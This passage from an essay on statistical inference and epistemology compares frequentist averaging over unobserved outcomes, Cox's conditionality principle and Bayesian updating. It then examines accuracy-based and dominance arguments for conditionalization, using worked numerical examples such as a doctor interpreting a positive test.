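Defenders of the likelihood principle blame the p-value instead, and a measure based on likelihoods can have a guarantee of its own. *E-values as statistical evidence* discusses measures whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. The ratio of the likelihoods of two hypotheses chosen in advance is one such measure. If the first hypothesis is true, the chance that the ratio will ever reach 20 to 1 in favour of the second is at most one in twenty, however long the researcher keeps collecting data. This fits well with Birnbaum's final view, in which he still found the likelihood principle plausible when there are only two hypotheses, both named beforehand.

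A frequentist can also point to repeated use in the actual world. Jerzy Neyman, who developed confidence intervals, stressed that coverage applies to a series of experiments on different quantities as well as to repetitions of one experiment (*Probability and Statistical Inference*). A laboratory that reports thousands of 95% intervals can expect about 95% of them to contain the true value. It therefore has an ordinary reason to care about the average, just as the woman would have a reason to pay if she faced further rounds with Omega.

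Calculating coverage also requires no prior for the unknown quantity, since coverage is the same whatever the true value is. A frequentist can fix and publish her rule before anyone has seen the data. Cox notes that some fields use statistics mainly because they need agreed rules for assessing evidence. A regulator who compares many companies' results won't want each company to choose its own prior, or to pick an analysis after seeing which one makes its product look best.

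These are good reasons to average over readings, and none of them depends on concern for a ruled-out world. But they don't favour averaging over the two instruments, and the only advantage of doing that is shorter intervals. The rule with 95% coverage for each instrument also covers the truth 95% of the time over a career, and a regulator can publish it in advance just as easily. Its guarantee is more robust, because it doesn't depend on how the woman came to use an instrument. If the coin has an unknown bias and selects the imprecise instrument 80% of the time, the averaged rule covers the truth only 92% of the time, while the other rule still covers it 95% of the time.

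### Which cases are relevant

A frequentist who follows Cox will average over some unobserved results but not others. Cox proposed that the results in the average should resemble the actual one as closely as possible in every respect that doesn't help distinguish between values of the unknown quantity. Statisticians call such a feature *ancillary* if its probabilities are the same whatever the true value is. The woman conditions on the choice of instrument because it is ancillary, but she averages over other readings because her reading is not.

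This boundary is sensible, but it sometimes includes too many cases and sometimes too few. In a drug trial, a computer randomly assigns patients to the drug or a placebo. The assignment is ancillary, since its probabilities don't depend on whether the drug works. Everyone also knows the assignment by the time the results arrive. But standard tests work by calculating how the results would have looked under assignments the computer did not make. *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) accepts the principle for Cox's instruments but warns that its general form would make doctors disregard randomisation, which supports their most powerful statistical tools.

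Peña and Berger give a case where the boundary depends on something trivial. Two readings are each equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If they differ, the true value is exactly halfway between them. If they agree, the woman guesses that both are too low and is right half the time. Her method is right 75% of the time overall, but she can always see whether she is certain or guessing. Whether the readings differ is ancillary, so under Cox's rule she should report 100% when they differ and 50% when they agree. Now suppose that the chance of a high reading depends on the true value by a tiny amount, such as one part in 10¹⁰⁰. Whether the readings differ is then no longer ancillary, so the rule no longer requires her to condition on it, although nothing of practical importance has changed.

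An experiment may also have two ancillary features that lead to different answers. Peña and Berger take an example from Evans in which an experiment gives two readings, each 1 or 2, and the woman wants to choose between hypotheses A and B.

| Readings | 1 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if A is true | 2/12 | 2/12 | 4/12 | 4/12 |
| Probability if B is true | 1/12 | 3/12 | 5/12 | 3/12 |

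She gets 1 and 1, which is twice as probable under A, so she chooses A. How often her method finds A when A is true depends on which reading she conditions on. The first reading is 1 a third of the time under both hypotheses, so it is ancillary, and her method succeeds in half of the cases where it is 1. The second reading is 1 half the time under both hypotheses, so it is ancillary too, but her method succeeds in a third of the cases where it is 1. If she conditions on both readings, only her actual result is left, and there is nothing to average over. Peña and Berger know of no restricted version of the principle that always determines which feature to use. The likelihood ratio is two to one whichever she picks, and Cox noted in 1958 that methods based only on such ratios avoid the problem.

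### A production line and a Bayesian

In one of Peña and Berger's examples, averaging over the instruments seems right. A company regularly tests whether a production line has gone out of adjustment, and stopping the line is expensive. The company has an old instrument and a new one, and each is available half the time because another line shares them. After weighing the costs, the company decides to limit false alarms to 5% overall. If it applied the 5% limit to each instrument separately, it would miss more faults and lose money.

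However, the company can ignore the instrument it did not use today. Peña and Berger point out that its best test is also the one a *Bayesian* would choose. A Bayesian gives the unknown quantity a prior and then chooses updatefully. In Cox's test, an imprecise reading of 12.8 and a precise reading of 5.1 are each about 2.2 times as probable if the true value is 10 as if it is zero. A company that knows its costs and how often faults occur can work out that it should stop the line when this ratio exceeds 2.2, whichever instrument it used. By the regrouping argument, the unused instrument adds only a constant, so the Bayesian's best policy conditions on the data anyway.

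The same is true of the intervals. Suppose the woman loses 51 points for a miss and 1 point for each unit of half-width, and that her prior is too spread out to affect the answer. Her best half-width is 2.7 with the precise instrument and 16.8 with the imprecise one. These are the same intervals that the averaged rule gives, but she reaches them by considering only the instrument she used. She would give the wider interval a 91% probability of containing the truth, so she would object to the 95% label in the frequentist's report.

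Under a fixed average standard, changing the coin's odds changes the interval. When the imprecise instrument comes up one time in ten, the averaged rule shortens its interval from 16.8 to 9.7, as if the penalty for a miss had dropped from 51 points to 20. The woman's penalties have not changed, so the Bayesian keeps the interval at 16.8. If someone else has imposed the standard, as the employer did with the umbrella, the woman may have good reason to meet it as efficiently as she can. The standard then reflects what her employer will accept, which may have little to do with how accurate today's measurement is.

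The Bayesian also averages, but she holds the reading fixed and averages over the values of the quantity that she has not ruled out, whereas the frequentist holds the quantity fixed and averages over readings, including many she knows she did not get. The Bayesian's 95% intervals are not guaranteed to contain the truth 95% of the time for each true value. Suppose her prior for the quantity is a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 10, and she uses the imprecise instrument. Her intervals then have a half-width of 13.9, shorter than the frequentist's 19.6, and on average over her prior they contain the truth 95% of the time. But if the true value is 30, they contain it only 41% of the time.

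## Planning what to believe before the evidence arrives

To *conditionalize* on some evidence is to set one's new probability for every claim equal to one's old probability for it given that evidence. A Bayesian who does this updates on the evidence she gets and ignores the evidence she did not get. But one of the best-known defences of the rule, from Greaves and Wallace's *Justifying conditionalisation* (2006), uses an average that includes evidence she will never receive. They argue that a person can expect conditionalizing to bring her beliefs closest to the truth.

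Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of being infected. A test comes back positive 80% of the time if the patient is infected and 20% of the time if not. The doctor's inaccuracy is the squared distance between her probability of infection and the truth, which counts as 1 if the patient is infected and 0 if not. The table shows her inaccuracy in each world if she stays at 0.5, conditionalizes on the result, or adopts 0.8 whatever the result.

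| World | Prior | Stay at 0.5 | 0.8 after a positive, 0.2 after a negative | 0.8 whatever the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected, positive | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Not infected, positive | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Infected, negative | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Not infected, negative | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Average by the prior | | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

Planning to conditionalize has the lowest expected inaccuracy, and no other plan that depends only on the test result does as well. To see why, suppose she gives infection a probability of p and considers holding a belief of x. Her expected inaccuracy is

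$$p(1-x)^2+(1-p)x^2=(x-p)^2+p(1-p),$$

which is lowest when x equals p. Measures with this property are called *strictly proper*: anyone who uses one expects her own probabilities to be more accurate than any others. Among the worlds with a positive test, the probability of infection is 0.8, so 0.8 is the best belief to plan for them. Among the others it is 0.2. Adding the groups together gives the best plan, as it did for the umbrella.

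Greaves and Wallace's result holds for any strictly proper measure of inaccuracy, but not for every measure. If inaccuracy were the absolute difference between a probability and the truth value (1 or 0), someone with a probability of 0.8 would expect to be less inaccurate by becoming certain. *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (Pettigrew and Briggs 2018) describes a practical counterpart that Peter Brown proved in 1976. Brown scored each plan for updating by how well its beliefs would guide later choices, and showed that conditionalizing has the best expected score, calculated with the prior.

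### After a positive test

Now suppose the test is positive. Under the best plan, the doctor should then believe 0.8. But the last column of the table shows that, averaged over all four worlds using her prior, holding 0.8 has a penalty of 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 for staying at 0.5. In the worlds with a positive test, 0.8 adds only 0.08 to the average, compared with 0.125 for 0.5. In the worlds with a negative test, it adds 0.26. The plan avoids that larger penalty because it has her believe 0.2 in those worlds.

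Why should she carry out the plan? If she judges beliefs by her new probabilities, 0.8 is best, but she has those probabilities only if she has already updated. If she uses her old ones, 0.5 is still best, but she is counting worlds with a negative test, which she has ruled out.

She could instead use her old probabilities to rank plans, as she did before the test. The worlds with a negative test would then cancel out, and she would arrive at 0.8. Pettigrew and Briggs consider this and find it unclear why she should still use a prior that leaves out something she now knows. In *Best Laid Plans*, Topey gives the name "Follow-Through" to the missing premise that if a person must plan to update by some rule, she must also update by it when the evidence comes.

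The woman with the umbrella didn't have this difficulty, because she could use her updated probabilities to choose between her acts. The doctor can't use updated probabilities here, because the argument is supposed to justify them.

### Keeping to the plan

One answer is that rational people carry out their plans, at least when they allowed for everything that has happened since. The philosopher Sarah Paul calls this principle "Diachronic Continence". The principle resembles Demski's complaint about the woman who plans to go to the shop even if it is closed and then turns back. If the doctor accepts the principle, she should move to 0.8, because she planned for a positive test.

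Rooyakkers (2024), in *All About Actual Accuracy-Dominance*, doubts that the principle is about belief at all. People who abandon their plans waste time and effort, but this practical failing doesn't show that they have responded badly to evidence. The principle also doesn't apply to a doctor who reads the result without having planned for it, although she too should presumably become more confident that the patient is infected.

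The principle also cannot cover every plan. The plan with the best possible average is to believe all and only the truths, whatever they turn out to be, and it has an inaccuracy of zero in every world. Nobody thinks the doctor is irrational for failing to carry it out. Greaves and Wallace exclude it because she would need information she doesn't have. Zendejas Medina, in *Just as Planned*, excludes it by holding that a person must carry out the best plan for a given condition only if she has learned that the condition holds. This limit is sensible, and it means that having the best average is not enough to make a plan binding.

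In Ahmed and Salow's example of an unmarked clock, an observer can read the hand only to within one position. If she conditionalizes on what she reads, she always becomes two-thirds confident of the wrong answer about whether the hand's position is odd or even, so her inaccuracy is always 4/9, compared with 1/4 if she had stayed at one half. Greaves and Wallace's theorem doesn't apply, because it requires the possible pieces of evidence not to overlap. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, proves that the best plan in general is to conditionalize on the fact that one *learned* the evidence. The observer learns "52, 53 or 54" only when the hand points to 53, so this plan would make her certain of 53 in that case, and it would give her the right answer at every other position too.

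But she can't tell by looking that she has learned exactly that the hand points to 52, 53 or 54. On Zendejas Medina's principle, she needs to carry out only the best plan for that condition, which is to have a credence of two-thirds. He can therefore defend conditionalizing even here, but he must then allow her to follow a rule that she could have known would do worse than ignoring the clock.

People also fail to do what they plan. Schoenfield discusses a pilot who works out that she has enough fuel, then notices that she is flying high enough for lack of oxygen to impair her reasoning. Believing what her evidence supports would be the most accurate plan to *follow*. But if she *makes* that plan, she may miscalculate and become confident of something false, so it might be better to plan to suspend judgement. Topey replies that the best plan to make is also the best plan to follow if we count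 a plan as available only when she can be sure of carrying it out. He thinks the real question is how far we should idealise the people whose reasoning we assess.

### Stopping at the plan

Another response is to accept that the argument is only about plans. Kenny Easwaran has defended a rule that requires a person to *plan* to conditionalize. This should suit those who agree with Hedden that rationality concerns single moments. But it leaves open whether the person must follow the plan once the evidence arrives, which is what most people wanted to know. A doctor who makes the right plan satisfies the rule even if she then sees a positive result and becomes *less* confident that the patient is infected.

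Rooyakkers considers treating the plan as a description of how she is disposed to respond. Her loss of confidence would then show that she never had the right plan. This works only if her dispositions determine exactly what she will come to believe, which is true of few people.

Even the rule about plans may be too strong. In an example from Horowitz (2025), *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, a pet buyer chooses between a green lizard, a red salamander and a spotted salamander. She likes you to be right, and she can make her choice match what you believe. If you learn that she is buying a salamander and are certain that it is red, she will buy the red one. If you are undecided, she will toss a coin. A credence of one half in red has an inaccuracy of 0.25, while certainty of red has an inaccuracy of zero. The plan with the best result is therefore to become certain of red, though you have no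 more evidence for red than for spotted.

As with Omega's payment, the outcome depends on how the person would respond, so one can't score every plan with the same probabilities. Greaves and Wallace's calculation assumes that the doctor's belief about the infection doesn't affect whether the patient has it. That is true of most beliefs, but Horowitz thinks anyone who evaluates a plan naturally considers what will be true when she carries it out.

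Horowitz concludes that conditionalizing is a bad plan but a good *disposition*. We can assess a disposition from the outside by asking whether a person responds only to what she has learned, and in a way that fits her earlier beliefs. Someone who thinks lizards are green, and becomes confident that the pet is green on learning that it is a lizard, passes this test. This seems a good description of what is right about updating. But once we say that good reasoners respond only to what they have learned, we no longer need the average over possible worlds to recommend conditionalizing.

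### The evidence as the reason

The simplest answer is that the positive test is itself the doctor's reason. A positive result is four times as likely if the patient is infected as if not, and she started at even odds, so she should now put the odds of infection at four to one. She doesn't need to have planned anything or to care how accurate she would have been after a negative result.

Defenders of the accuracy approach would like to derive this instead of assuming it. They might grant that the evidence requires the doctor to be certain of the test result, and then use the prior to choose among the remaining beliefs. Rooyakkers notes that this gives the right answer for some measures of accuracy and the wrong one for others. Suppose we score the doctor's probabilities for all four worlds in the table by squared distance. She must give the two worlds with a negative test a probability of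 zero. The split of the rest that does best on the prior's full average is 0.65 to 0.35, so her probability of infection is 0.65, not 0.8. This happens because the average still includes the worlds she has ruled out, which keeps her closer to her old opinion.

Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, solve this by leaving those worlds out of the sum. The doctor keeps the old weights of the two worlds with a positive test and minimises

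$$0.4(1-x)^2+0.1x^2,$$

which gives x = 0.8. Dmitri Gallow objected in 2019 that this is not a genuine expected value, since the weights add up to only one half, and that nobody had explained why she may ignore the other worlds. His own explanation, as Rooyakkers reports it, is that learning something can rationally change what a person values. Once the doctor knows that the test was positive, she has sufficient reason to stop valuing accuracy in worlds where it was negative. He gives every belief the same constant value there, so those worlds drop out of the comparison.

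Fallenstein considered and rejected a similar description of updating as a change in what one cares about. The description works better for beliefs like the doctor's. Her opinion doesn't affect which worlds fit the evidence, and Gallow's constant can be any number, so there is no difficulty about where to set the zero point. Still, Gallow states the reason for ignoring ruled-out worlds as a premise. Someone who refuses to pay Omega could likewise say that learning how the coin landed is a sufficient reason to stop valuing the $10,000.

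Pettigrew objects that all these arguments, including his own with Leitgeb, use the doctor's old probabilities to evaluate her new belief, even though she knows the old ones are defective because they don't reflect the test. This may overstate the defect. The result shows that she was wrong to be unsure how the test would turn out, but not that she was wrong to think infection four times as likely given a positive test. The new belief relies only on that ratio. But he is right that accepting the ratio before the test doesn't prove that she must accept it afterwards.

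### Better in every world

Pettigrew and Briggs try to avoid averaging over worlds. Some theorists, such as Buchak, reject expected value as a standard, and even those who accept it may ask why the average should use this particular prior. Pettigrew and Briggs therefore assess a prior and a plan together, adding the inaccuracy of the beliefs a person holds before the evidence to the inaccuracy of those she plans to hold afterwards. They prove that if the plan does not conditionalize on the prior, some other prior and plan have a lower total inaccuracy in every world. In Leong's two-sided game, a comparison in every world similarly replaced an average.

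As an example, we can score the doctor's probabilities for all four worlds by squared distance, both before and after the test. Suppose she has the original prior, and plans to become certain of the test result but keep her probability of infection at 0.5.

| Probability of infection after the test | Prior for the four worlds, in order | Total inaccuracy if the test is right | Total inaccuracy if the test misleads |
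|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 whatever the result | 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | 1.04 | 1.64 |
| 0.6 after a positive, 0.4 after a negative | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.98 | 1.58 |
| 0.8 after a positive, 0.2 after a negative | 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.62 | 2.42 |

The second row beats the first by 0.06 in every world, which shows without any averaging that the doctor's prior and plan don't fit together. Pettigrew and Briggs also prove that no other pair does better in every world than a coherent prior with a plan to conditionalize on it. The original theorem made a slightly stronger claim, which failed for evidence with a prior probability of zero because conditionalizing doesn't limit what one plans to believe after receiving such evidence. Rooyakkers's amended version also requires a person to plan to be certain of whatever evidence she receives.

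The third row is the relevant one for a doctor who has already seen the result. It keeps her actual prior and conditionalizes on it, but it doesn't beat the first row in every world, because it does much worse if the test result is misleading. The theorem shows that something is wrong with combining her prior and her plan to stay at 0.5, but it doesn't show which of them she should change, and the pair that beats hers changes both. Once the test is positive, she can no longer change her prior. She can only choose her new belief, and 0.8 is more accurate than 0.5 if the patient is infected and less accurate if not.

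An older betting argument, due to David Lewis, has the same limit. Suppose a bookmaker knows that the doctor plans to stay at 0.5. Before the test, he sells her a bet for 80 cents that pays $1 if the patient is infected, with a refund if the test is negative. By her prior, the price is fair. He also makes an even bet of 15 cents with her on the test result, which she wins if it is positive. If the test is positive, he buys the first bet back for 50 cents, which she then also considers fair. She loses 15 cents whatever the result. But the bookmaker can't guarantee that she loses if he arrives only after the result, because he has to trade with her before the test as well.

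Pettigrew and Briggs think their theorem shows that a person's earlier and later beliefs should fit together, since it is better to be accurate over a lifetime than at one moment. They admit that a sceptic can deny that accuracy over time matters, and they aren't sure how to settle that dispute. They also deny that the theorem tells someone with a given prior what she must believe after the evidence. They compare this to a man who buys cinema tickets in the morning and sells them to a friend that afternoon for slightly less. He would have had more money if he had done neither, but he has changed his mind about going, so selling is now sensible.

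The dominance argument therefore strengthens the case for planning to update, but it doesn't show that someone must follow the plan once the evidence arrives. A doctor who stays at 0.5 after a positive test can say that she has changed her mind about how much such a result shows. A critic would have to argue that nothing she learned justified the change, which is a claim about her evidence.

Rooyakkers proposes a dominance argument for updating itself. Its premise is that someone who has learned E should ignore worlds without E when judging how accurate her beliefs are. Many people will accept this more readily about beliefs than about money, because they only want their beliefs to be accurate in the actual world. But a doctor who accepts the premise has already agreed to disregard the worlds in which the test was negative, so the comparison that follows can't be her reason for doing so.
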